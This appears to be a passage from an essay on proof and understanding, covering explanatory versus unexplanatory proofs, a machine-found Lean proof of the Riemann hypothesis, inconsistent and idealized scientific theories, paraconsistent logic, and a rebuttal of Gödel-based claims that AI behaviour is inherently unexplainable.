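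A simpler example, which counts symbols instead of steps, shows how such a gap can arise. Let N be a number as large as f(4, 4). The method behind Gödel's unprovable sentence also yields a sentence H that is true exactly if H has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than N symbols. If H had such a proof, Peano arithmetic could also prove by calculation that the proof exists, which would refute H. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, H has no such proof and is therefore true. Peano arithmetic can prove H by checking every string of fewer than N symbols, but its proof must have at least N symbols. Second-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it can prove H by repeating the argument above, which takes a modest number of pages.

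The length of the shortest proof therefore depends on the system as well as the theorem. Similarly, a concept nobody has invented yet might shorten the explanation of the chess ending.

### Two proofs of the same sum

Even a three-line proof can seem to leave out the reason. Consider the fact that 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5050.

One proof that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 uses induction. Call the sum S(n). The formula is true for n = 1, since 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it is true for n, then S(n + 1) = n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so it is also true for n + 1. It is therefore true for every n, and S(100) = 100 × 101/2 = 5050.

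The other proof pairs the numbers from 1 to 100, written in a row, with the same numbers written in reverse underneath. The first column contains 1 and 100, which add up to 101. Each step to the right raises the top number by one and lowers the bottom number by one, so every column adds up to 101. There are 100 columns, so the two rows together add up to 10,100, and one row adds up to half of that, or 5,050.

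Both proofs are valid, but most people who see them feel that only the pairing shows why the sum is 5050. The induction doesn't show where the formula came from, and somebody had to guess it before the proof could start.

In 1978, the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a property that distinguishes something in the theorem from other members of its family. If we substitute another member, the proof should either break down or become a proof of a related theorem. The pairing proof does well on this test because it depends on the numbers being evenly spaced. The hundred numbers 3, 7, 11, ..., 399 are also evenly spaced, so every column adds up to 402 and their sum is 100 × 402/2 = 20,100. The squares 1, 4, 9, ..., 10,000 are not evenly spaced. Their first column adds up to 10,001 and their second to 9,805, so the proof breaks down, and their sum follows a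 different kind of formula. Induction can prove that formula too, once somebody supplies it, but neither induction proof highlights the spacing.

Steiner's test resembles Woodward's, which is based on what would happen if something were different, but nobody can intervene on a number such as 7. A familiar weakness of Steiner's test is that someone has to decide which family matters, because the numbers from 1 to 100 belong to many.

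Marc Lange argued in 2009 that inductive proofs in general don't explain what they prove, and his argument doesn't rely on anyone's intuitions about particular proofs. Take the formula S(n) = n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the first n positive integers. If the usual induction explains why the formula holds for every n, then its holding for 1 is part of the reason it holds for 5. But a proof can equally well start at 5, where the sum is 15 and the formula gives 5 × 6/2. It goes up from there as before, and it can also go down, because if the formula holds for n, then S(n − 1) = n(n + 1)/2 − n = (n − 1)n/2. If this proof explains as well, then the formula's holding for 5 is part of the reason it holds for 1. Explanations can't be circular, and Lange saw no reason why only the proof from 1 would explain, so he concluded that neither does.

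Alan Baker replied in 2010 that the two proofs differ, because the one that starts from 5 needs two inductive steps and the one that starts from 1 needs only one. It would be reasonable to count only the simpler proof as the explanation. One can also deny that a general fact explains its instances. The first five numbers add up to 15 because of what those five numbers are, regardless of what is true of the rest.

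Either reply blocks Lange's conclusion, but neither shows that the induction about 5050 explains anything. Boolos's short proof, which consists of two inductions, one inside the other, seems to explain very well why f(5, 5) has property D. So whether an induction explains probably depends on the step from n to n + 1. In Boolos's proof, that step follows the way f builds each value from earlier ones, whereas in the proof about the sum it is a line of algebra that works because someone guessed the right formula.

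### Proofs that nobody can read through

Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls that Ludwig Wittgenstein wanted proofs to be surveyable, meaning that people must be able to recognize and reproduce them. A surveyable proof in this sense need not be short or easy. Philosophers now mostly use the word for a proof that a human can read through and check.

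The best-known proof that settles a question without explaining it is Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-color theorem. The theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries have different colors. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth color, and considered one with as few countries as possible. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that such a map would have to contain at least one of them but couldn't contain any. For each arrangement, one can shrink the map, color the smaller map with four colors, and turn the result into a four-coloring of the original. A computer checked this for every arrangement, which no one could have done by hand.

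In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted this proof had changed what they meant by "proof", because part of their evidence was now the empirical claim that a machine had worked properly. Paul Teller answered a year later that surveyability, meaning that a person can check the whole argument, isn't part of what makes something a proof, and that people need it only to tell whether they have one.

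Later events support Teller. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, describes two of them. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof, which still used a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in the proof assistant Coq, whose kernel, a small program, checked each inference, so mathematicians no longer had to trust code written for this one theorem.

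None of this made the proof more explanatory. It is easy to see why three colors aren't always enough, because a map can have four countries that all touch one another. But in Robertson and colleagues' version, the reason four are enough is that a computer checked 633 cases and found no problem in any of them.

Surveyability doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, describes his search for the simplest possible axiom for the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A single operation can express all three. It is called NAND, and p·q is false if p and q are both true, and true otherwise. "Not p", for example, is p·p. In January 2000, having ruled out all shorter equations, Wolfram went through the 288,684 candidates with six NANDs. Twenty-five got past the first tests, and two turned out to be enough to generate all of this logic.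 One of them is:

((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r

It takes a minute to check that NAND obeys this equation. If r is false, both main parts of the left side are true, so their NAND is false. If r is true, the first part is equivalent to "p and q" and the second to "not p". These can't both be true, so their NAND is true.

The hard part is showing that every other law of NAND follows from the equation. Wolfram's computer did this by deriving three axioms that Henry Sheffer had published in 1913. With current software, deriving Sheffer's second axiom takes 125 steps and deriving his third takes 504. A patient reader could check every step, but Wolfram, who found the equation, still asks why it works.

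Failures are easier to explain here than successes. The shorter equation ((p·p)·q)·(q·p) = q fails because an operation on three values obeys it, and ordinary logic has no such operation. This is so even though NAND and NOR ("neither p nor q") are the only operations on true and false that obey the equation. Nobody has given a comparable reason why the six-NAND equation succeeds. A reader who has checked the hundreds of steps in its proof knows that it does, but would have to start again to find out whether a slightly different equation also succeeds.

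### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis was for a long time the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where this sum doesn't converge. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. His conjecture is equivalent to a tight limit on how unevenly the prime numbers are spread.

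On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 modules, written for the proof assistant Lean. The four-page note that came with it didn't contain the argument. As Fukui recounts, Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the proof, and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document. His note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. *« C'était une blague »* (2026), from the French news site Le Fil IA, reports that he withdrew that figure three days later and said it had been a joke. He also admitted that the code was full of junk, but pointed out that it compiles.

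The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, based on four findings.

The formal statement means what it should. Specialists wrote and vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before the proof existed. Fukui describes an early version that depended on the value Lean assigns to ζ(1), where the function is undefined. If Lean had happened to assign zero, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The current version excludes s = 1.

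Dozens of people have compiled the code on their own machines. Two independent tools also showed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, which rules out a proof of a different theorem with the same name.

Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, working from an exported file that lists every inference. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the file's size as about 61.6 billion bytes. A checker called con-leche accepted it in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads. In 2005 Ketland considered a derivation of 100 million symbols unfeasible in practice, and this file is roughly 600 times as long. Machines can now check much longer proofs than they could then, but the length of proof a person can read hasn't changed.

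The proof uses three axioms beyond the basic rules of Lean, the same three that Mathlib uses throughout:

- Propositional extensionality (propext) treats two statements that imply each other as equal.
- Quotient soundness (Quot.sound) lets a mathematician group objects together, as when treating 1/2 and 2/4 as one fraction, and makes the members of a group equal.
- Choice (Classical.choice) supplies an element of any collection that isn't empty.

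A flaw in Lean's own logic could let a checker accept a proof of something false, but two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot do so. That proof assumes set theory, and by the second incompleteness theorem some such assumption was unavoidable. Anyone who still doubts a proof these checkers accept would therefore have to doubt set theory or the computers running them.

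One critic, Nielsen, concluded that the code proves only a tautology, because a condition named anyGeometry looks like a geometric requirement but is defined as "true", so everything meets it. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the archive, which took 52 hours of computer time, and confirmed that the proof of the theorem passes through this empty condition. This does not invalidate the proof. Schiller gives the example of a certificate with two entries, one that just records "true" and one that records 5 = 2 + 3. A proof can carry the whole certificate along and draw its conclusion from the arithmetic. The checks establish the theorem whatever the definitions along the way mean, so anyone who wants to understand the proof can't rely on the names in it.

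*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out the general plan of the proof in three steps. The first is an estimate that a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x, measured against its expected value, stays below roughly √x on long stretches, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. Second, a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would leave a trace in this sum that the estimate rules out. Third, zeros off the line where the real part is 1/2 come in mirror pairs across it, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left. A separate check in Lean confirmed that the conclusion follows from the estimate. The difficult part is the estimate, which depends on a chain of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

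The written accounts all stop there. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, then reduces the estimate to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The newest outline, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), is a short derivation dated December 2 that also leaves an arithmetic bound underived. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

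The code has shrunk much faster. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and by the next day it had passed Rubinstein's checks. At an optimistic ten seconds a line, a person reading without sleep would need five and a half years for the original and nine days for the rewrite. The proof is getting close to surveyable, but someone who read all of it might still not know why the estimate holds.

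### Does it count as a proof?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that mathematicians should want more from a proof than a formal derivation, because a proof must also be intelligible and people must be able to share it. Proof is special because it lets a person believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since in principle she can check it all herself. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians can grasp the ideas, discuss them and repair the proofs.

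The Lean and Mathlib communities have "full confidence" in the result, and it is hard to see what more they could have checked. They certify that the theorem follows from the axioms, which conflicts less than it may seem with De Toffoli and Duede's complaint that people haven't gained what proofs used to give them. The communities don't claim otherwise, since they look forward to work that will explain the new ideas.

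The file Alpöge released is a proof in the sense used in logic. It seems better to keep that sense and say separately that nobody has explained the proof yet. If a proof had to be intelligible, the same file could be a proof for one audience and not for another. That requirement would also obscure a practical difference. A number theorist can already rely on the Riemann hypothesis to prove something else, but she can't use the same method on another problem without knowing why it works.

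De Toffoli and Duede have a point about trust, though, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks instead of taking an expert's word for the theorem. But someone who reruns them still learns only that the theorem is true, like the student who learns from a reliable source that the moon causes the tides. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between what mathematicians now know to be true and what they understand. The mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman have proposed an open collaboration to close this gap, and one of its goals is a proof that people can read.

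Formal checking can also help people understand. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, once submitted a sixty-page proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it and advised him to formalize it in Lean. To do so, he had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over. He needed a certain expression never to equal a square number, but he had shown only that it isn't the square of a polynomial. The second doesn't imply the first, since t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial and yet equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. Lean didn't find the mistake for him, but formalizing the proof narrowed his search to that one claim.

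Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had seen this situation coming. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warned in August of a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. He divides work on a problem into five stages:

1. Generation, in which someone or something produces a proof.
2. Verification that the proof is correct.
3. Exposition, which presents it so that other mathematicians can follow.
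4. Acceptance, in which they digest the result and use it in their own work.
5. Canonical form, in which the result enters textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

When proofs were scarce, people usually had to understand a problem to solve it, so mathematicians could treat a steady supply of proofs as a sign that the rest of their work was going well. With AI, proving a result no longer implies understanding it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was verified in about a day, but its exposition is still unfinished. On the day of its release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results in order of how well people had digested them, with this one last.

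Better writing by AI would speed up exposition, but Tao doubts that it would be enough. When a human author struggles with a step, the proof usually shows signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers can see where to slow down. A polished machine-written proof may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao thinks that reaching canonical form is the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one where AI can help least.

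Finding out why a proved result holds also brings little reward, because a mathematician who spends three years doing this for the estimate about primes will not have proved anything new. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that universities give credit for new "motivated explanations" much as they do for proofs of open problems. Sanderson has an interest in this, since he makes mathematical videos for a wide audience, but the proposal makes sense.

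## Theories understood despite contradictions and gaps

A proof can establish a theorem that nobody understands. People have also understood a great deal with the help of theories that contradicted themselves, or seemed to. This is surprising because in classical logic an inconsistent theory proves every statement, a result called explosion. If a theory proves both P and not-P, then P gives "P or Q" for any Q, and "P or Q" together with not-P gives Q by disjunctive syllogism. The same steps would prove not-Q, so a proof in such a theory is no evidence for its conclusion.

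If a hospital database gives one patient two birth dates, a clerk distrusts both dates but still relies on the blood types. She doesn't use the contradiction to draw unrelated conclusions, such as that everyone on the ward is allergic to penicillin. Mathematicians and physicists have handled much deeper contradictions in much the same way.

### A slope, a spectral line and a set

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed the calculus in the seventeenth century. One of its basic tasks is to find how steeply a curve rises at a point. For the curve y = x², take a second point a small distance h further along. The average slope between the two points is

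((x + h)² − x²)/h = (2xh + h²)/h = 2x + h.

Setting h to zero gives a slope of 2x, which is 6 at x = 3. The answer is correct, but dividing by h makes sense only if h isn't zero, and the last step sets it to zero.

The philosopher George Berkeley attacked this reasoning in *The Analyst* in 1734. He argued that mathematicians could not assume an increment, then say there was none and still keep the result, and he mocked the vanishing increments as "ghosts of departed quantities". *A philosophical history of infinitesimals* (Kanovei, Katz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jean d'Alembert objected later in the century that a quantity is either something or nothing, and called a state in between a "chimera". Mathematicians needed nearly two hundred years to give the calculus a coherent foundation, according to *Ghosts of Departed Errors* (Boman, 2017).

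Calculus is usually founded on limits. The slope of y = x² is the number that 2x + h approaches as h gets closer to zero, and h never has to equal zero. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson found another foundation, which allows infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If h is infinitesimal, the slope is the ordinary number infinitely close to 2x + h, which is 2x, and nobody has to claim that the two are equal. Kanovei and colleagues describe a recent version that is consistent as long as the standard axioms of set theory are.

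In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, an electron circles a nucleus. In classical mechanics, the electrical attraction must supply the force that keeps the electron on its circle, so ke²/r² = mv²/r, where m, v and r are the electron's mass, speed and distance from the nucleus, e is its charge and k is a constant. Bohr added that mvr must be a whole number n times ħ, Planck's constant divided by 2π. Together the two equations allow only certain orbits, with energies of −13.6/n² electronvolts. When the electron drops from the third orbit to the second, the atom gives off light with an energy of 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 656 nanometers. Physicists had measured hydrogen's red line at this wavelength long before, but had not been able to derive the wavelength from the properties of the electron.

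However, the classical theory of electricity and light predicts that a charge moving in a circle radiates all the time, so the electron would lose energy and spiral into the nucleus in less than a billionth of a second. Bohr assumed that an electron in an allowed orbit doesn't radiate, while physicists kept using the classical theory for light that had left the atom.

Naive set theory assumes that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the condition "is not a member of itself". Let R be the set of all sets that meet it. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it isn't a member. If R isn't a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member. Gottlob Frege had based his theory of arithmetic on an axiom that implies the naive assumption, and Russell wrote to him about the problem in 1902.

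Most mathematics survived because it had never needed such a strong assumption. Forming the set of even numbers, for instance, only requires selecting from the whole numbers. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo proposed axioms that allow a set to be formed by selecting the members of an existing set that meet a condition. They also provide a few ways to build larger sets, such as collecting all the subsets of a given set. Russell's argument then shows only that no set contains everything. For any set A, the set of those members of A that aren't members of themselves can't belong to A, because the contradiction would return if it did. Proofs about numbers, curves and functions carried over with little change, but Frege's definition of three as the set of all three-membered sets did not, because no such set exists in Zermelo's theory.

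### Were these theories really inconsistent?

Peter Vickers doubts that science contains many inconsistent theories. In *Understanding Inconsistent Science* (2013), he examined eight alleged cases, including the early calculus and Bohr's model of the atom, and concluded that most look inconsistent only in reconstructions that depart too far from the history.

In the calculus, for example, Vickers separates the method from its justification, as Bangu (2014) explains in a review of *Understanding Inconsistent Science*. The method is a list of instructions, which doesn't contradict itself if it gives a single, correct answer to each problem. A contradiction arises only if someone justifies the method by asserting that the increment h both is and isn't zero. Newton had a justification much like the modern one but left it unpublished for years, and Leibniz treated infinitesimals as useful fictions.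 Johann Bernoulli is the most likely to have relied on the contradiction, since he wrote in 1691 that a quantity stays the same when one adds something infinitely small to it. But he was mostly interested in solving problems, not in why the method worked.

Philosophers disagree more about Bohr. Graham Priest counts the classical theory of electricity and light as part of Bohr's theory, which makes the theory inconsistent. Thomas Bartelborth replies that Bohr needed only the concept of charge and the law of electrical attraction. Muller (2014), in *The slaying of the iMongers*, adds that the contradiction is between two theories, and that a theory meant to succeed where an accepted one fails has to contradict it somewhere. (Muller also remarks that Bohr did not use Newton's law of motion. That can't be right, since the equation of forces that fixes the orbits is an application of it.)

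In *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, Vickers thinks this is largely a dispute about the name "Bohr's theory", which people can reasonably use for either set of assumptions. He would rather ask which statements conflict, whether anyone believed them all, and how people reasoned with them. These are better questions because their answers don't depend on which assumptions belong to which theory. Physicists noticed the conflict immediately, and those who took Bohr's assumptions seriously came to regard the classical theory as an approximation to something not yet discovered.

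Some real contradictions remain, though reviewers disagree about how many. Brown, in a review titled *Peter Vickers*, reports that Vickers accepts none of the cases as real contradictions, while Bangu counts two. Bangu is probably closer, since Vickers's own summary of his book allows for "genuine inconsistency". The clearer of the two cases comes from later work on Bohr's atom. Physicists assumed that slowly changing the conditions around an atom turns one allowed orbit into another. They also ruled out orbits that would take the electron through the nucleus. In 1926 Wolfgang Pauli showed that these assumptions conflict. Quantum mechanics replaced the theory that same year, so nobody had to resolve the conflict.

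Naive set theory isn't among the eight cases, and its inconsistency is harder to explain away because Frege had written down his axioms and rules. Russell's contradiction follows from them in a few lines.

### How reasoners contain the damage

Gustav Kirchhoff's 1882 theory of diffraction describes how light spreads after passing through a hole in a screen. He assumed that light in the hole behaves as if the screen weren't there, and derived a formula that predicts the light beyond the hole very well. The formula contradicts his assumption in the hole itself, but physicists still use it to predict the light beyond the hole.

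Vickers thinks this is typical. People who know that their assumptions are only approximately true are somewhat suspicious of every conclusion, and when they reach a contradiction they go back instead of deriving more from it. Explosion is therefore not a danger, because nobody carries out the derivation. This description is convincing, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding which conclusions to trust.

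Bryson Brown and Graham Priest offered one in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004). The reasoner divides the assumptions into consistent groups, or chunks, and lets only certain statements pass between them. Bergstra and Bethke (2014), in *Note on paraconsistency and reasoning about fractions*, give an exact definition. In the simplest case there is a source chunk S and a target chunk T. If Cn(X) is everything that follows from X in classical logic, and ρ is the set of statements that may pass from S to T, the conclusions are

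Cn(T ∪ (Cn(S) ∩ ρ)).

The reasoner works out what follows from S, keeps only the statements in ρ, adds them to T, and works out what follows from the result.

For the slope of x², both chunks contain ordinary algebra. S also contains the assumption that h isn't zero and the definition of the slope as ((x + h)² − x²)/h, while T contains the assumption that h = 0. The calculation has three steps:

1. In S, dividing by h gives slope = 2x + h.
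2. This equation passes to T.
3. In T, h is zero, so slope = 2x.

No chunk contains both assumptions about h. The limit on what may pass from S to T is essential because S also proves that h × (1/h) = 1. If that equation passed to T, where h is zero, the left side would be zero times something, and so 0 = 1.

Schoolchildren meet a similar problem with fractions. The fractions 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, but their numerators are 1 and 2. If equal fractions had equal numerators, 1 would equal 2. Bergstra and Bethke allow statements about numerators only in the source chunk and put the rule that makes 1/2 equal to 2/4 in the target chunk. People who are good at arithmetic seem to switch between the two views without noticing.

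The mathematician Chris Mortensen is skeptical of this strategy, although he used it with Benham and Priest to reconstruct how the physicist Paul Dirac reasoned about his delta function, which is zero everywhere except at one point but has an area of 1 under it. In a note to their paper, Mortensen objects that we normally believe a conclusion because we believe all the premises behind it, which nobody can do here. He regards the strategy as a way to discover results, not to prove them, and points out that mathematicians kept looking for a consistent theory of the delta function until Laurent Schwartz found one.

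The example of the slope of x² supports Mortensen. Chunk and permeate yields the right answer, but it doesn't explain why slope = 2x + h may pass between chunks while h × (1/h) = 1 may not. The theory of limits explains the difference. When h is zero, 2x + h has a value, which is the number it approaches as h shrinks. But h × (1/h) has no value when h is zero, though it equals 1 for every other h. Someone who knows this can tell in advance which steps are safe.

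### What paraconsistent logic adds

Chunk and permeate keeps classical logic within each chunk. Another approach is to replace classical logic with a paraconsistent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* defines a logic as paraconsistent if it isn't explosive, that is, if a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

One such logic, which Priest developed, lets a statement be true, false, or both. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true (true or both) whenever all its premises are. Suppose P is both true and false and Q is only false. Then not-P is at least true because P is false, and "P or Q" is at least true because P is true. Disjunctive syllogism, which infers Q from these two premises, is therefore invalid, and the derivation of Q from the contradiction stops at "P or Q".

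With a logic of this general kind, one can keep the naive assumption about sets and accept that Russell's set both is and isn't a member of itself. Ross Brady proved that this doesn't make every statement provable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* explains, he constructed a model in which the axioms of naive set theory and some contradictions hold, but some other statements do not.

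Paraconsistent logic tolerates contradictions by being weaker than classical logic. It doesn't accept disjunctive syllogism as a general rule, though people use it all the time, for example when they conclude that the keys must be on the table because they aren't in the coat. Supporters of paraconsistent logic still allow the rule where no contradiction is involved, but people then have to know which cases those are.

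Robert Meyer tried this approach on arithmetic in 1976. He combined Peano's axioms with a weaker logic and found a model that treats all even numbers as one object and all odd numbers as another. In this model, 0 = 2 is both true and false, but 0 = 1 is only false, so his theory can't prove that 0 = 1. The model is small enough to show this with the finitary methods Hilbert wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* concludes that Hilbert's goal is "largely achievable" with such logics. That seems generous, because Meyer's theory turned out to lack some theorems of ordinary Peano arithmetic that Hilbert wanted to protect.

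Vickers sees little use for paraconsistent logic in understanding science, and history mostly supports him. After Russell's paradox, nearly all mathematicians changed their axioms rather than their logic. But paraconsistent logic does show that explosion, the derivation of every statement from a contradiction, also depends on the rules of inference, so a contradictory theory need not be useless.

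### Can a false theory give understanding?

Unless Priest is right that some contradictions are true, an inconsistent theory is at least partly false. So anyone who gained understanding from one gained it from a partly false theory. The same is true of many consistent theories, because scientists often use idealizations, which are assumptions they know to be false but find helpful.

The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, with R a constant. The usual derivation falsely assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Yet the law is accurate to within one percent for ordinary air, and the derivation seems to show that squeezing a gas raises its pressure because the molecules hit the walls more often. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, describe the interpretation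 of this law as the front line of the debate.

Catherine Elgin rejects the view that "all or most of the propositional commitments" in genuine understanding are true (quoted in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*). She thinks a falsehood about a gas can be true enough for the purpose if it draws attention to features the gas really has. In *Scientific understanding*, De Regt likewise makes intelligibility, rather than truth, the crucial condition for understanding. *How false theories can yield genuine understanding* (De Regt and Gijsbers 2017) adds the condition that the theory be effective, meaning that it tends to lead to correct predictions, practical applications or fruitful new ideas.

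Michael Strevens thinks an idealization provides understanding by conveying something true. When a physicist sets the size of the molecules to zero, she tells her readers that molecular size makes no difference to the behavior she is explaining. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue similarly in *Idealizations and Understanding* that the false parts of an idealization are merely convenient, and that only the true parts have value for understanding. Khalifa also wrote the defense of non-factive understanding with Doyle and colleagues, who hold that even large departures from the truth need not prevent understanding. The two claims are compatible, because a falsehood can leave understanding intact without contributing to it.

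Bohr's atom is a harder test than the gas law, because Bohr didn't know which of his assumptions were false. His equations imply that doubling the charge of the nucleus would make the energies four times as large, which is correct for helium that has lost one of its two electrons. The operator of the box with ten switches couldn't answer questions about changes like this, so someone who can use Bohr's model does seem to understand something about atoms. But physicists who extended the model to ordinary helium, with both electrons, got the wrong energies, and in quantum mechanics electrons don't follow orbits. Physicists still accept Bohr's claims that the atom has fixed energy levels, that the light it emits carries away the difference between two of them, and that for a single electron the energies grow with the square of the charge.

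The view that understanding comes from the true parts fits this case better because it explains why the model answers some new questions correctly and fails on others. Calling the model effective only restates that it succeeded. But the true parts can be hard to identify except in hindsight. In 1913 nobody could have said which parts to keep, and Bohr could not derive the energy levels without the orbits. If people had to separate the true from the false before they counted as understanding anything, Bohr would not have qualified, and neither would most scientists working on a new subject.

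### Gaps, and what consistency still contributes

An incomplete theory is easier to accept than an inconsistent one because accepting it doesn't require believing a falsehood. Group theory and Peano arithmetic leave some statements undecided, and students learn to understand both. Often the gap has a clear explanation. Without the axiom about parallel lines, Euclid's geometry neither proves nor refutes that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. They do on a flat plane, but they add up to less in hyperbolic geometry, which satisfies all the other axioms. Someone who has seen both geometries knows why the remaining axioms can't settle the question and what kind of axiom would.

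A logic can be incomplete too, if its rules can't derive everything that follows from some premises. *Logic beyond completeness* argues that a system should be complete if computers run it by themselves, but that people who know the subject can do valuable work in incomplete systems that let them express more. Boolos's one-page proof is a good example. It uses second-order logic, which is incomplete in this sense, while in first-order logic, which is complete, the derivation is too long to write.

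Gaps in a theory still matter, because understanding a theory is different from understanding its subject. The small theory of addition that can't prove 0 and 1 are different is perfectly intelligible, but someone who knew only that theory would understand very little about numbers. How much we can learn about a subject from a theory depends heavily on which questions the theory leaves open. Contradictions matter for the same reason. Logicians understand exactly why naive set theory fails, but it is still not a good guide to sets.

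Consistency makes a theory much easier to use, although it doesn't produce understanding. A person can combine any statements of a consistent theory without risking a contradiction, but to use an inconsistent one she must also know which statements to keep apart, as a physicist knows not to apply Kirchhoff's formula in the hole. A student can't get that knowledge from the equations alone. It is also least reliable for new questions, which are the best test of understanding, because nobody has yet learned where the contradiction causes trouble in them.

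A contradiction can also show people where their understanding is weak. Berkeley found a step that users of the calculus relied on but couldn't justify, and Russell found an assumption about sets that was far stronger than mathematicians needed. Mathematicians repaired both theories with new ideas, not just by deleting a false statement. They based the calculus on limits, which also explain why some expressions have no slope at a point, and they built sets from sets they already had, which also explains why no set contains everything.

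## Do limits on proof set limits on understanding?

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic and recognizable axioms always leaves some statements undecided. Some writers conclude that parts of an AI system's behavior will always be beyond explanation. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A learned model is a formal system.
2. It is strong enough for the incompleteness theorems to apply.
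3. So some truths about it are unprovable.
4. What is unprovable cannot be explained.
5. So some truths about the model cannot be explained.

In Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy maps an AI's decisions onto conjectures about the natural numbers, and explanations of those decisions onto proofs. Since some true conjectures are unprovable, he concludes that some decisions must be unexplainable.

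### Where the argument fails

A network that rates chess positions has no axioms or theorems, so it isn't a formal system and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. Torkel Franzén's *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005) discusses misapplications of this kind, including an argument that applies the theorem to the Bible. We could treat every arithmetical statement a chatbot affirms as a theorem of a theory, but chatbots sometimes contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem covers only consistent theories.

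The second premise wrongly equates calculating with proving. A pocket calculator can multiply, but it can't prove statements about all numbers, and the theorem applies only to theories that can. Some AI models do write such proofs, for instance in the proof assistant Lean, but then the theorem applies to the theory behind Lean, whether a person or a model writes the proofs.

Even if a model did amount to a strong enough theory, the third premise wouldn't follow. Gödel's theorem would supply a truth that the model can't prove, which is different from a truth about the model that people can't prove. A fixed network's output for a given input can be calculated in finitely many steps, so even a weak theory, Robinson arithmetic, can prove what it is. The chess network described earlier has 768 inputs, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^768, or about 10^231, possible inputs. A program could try them all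 to find out whether the network ever rates a position above some number. The network's behavior is therefore decidable in principle. Nobody could finish the calculation, but the obstacle is its length, not incompleteness.

The fourth premise is false too. Suppose a program checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops if it finds one that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that this program runs forever. But we can explain why it does. The axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, so they can't be used to prove a falsehood. "Unprovable" means unprovable in a particular theory, and an explanation can use anything we know. An explanation also doesn't have to involve a proof, as when we explain why a car stalled.

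Yampolskiy avoids the first two premises by using a mapping, but he admits that the mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decisions. It therefore can't support his conclusion. For example, a bank could number its loan decisions and find that some of the numbers are prime, but this would not make those decisions indivisible.

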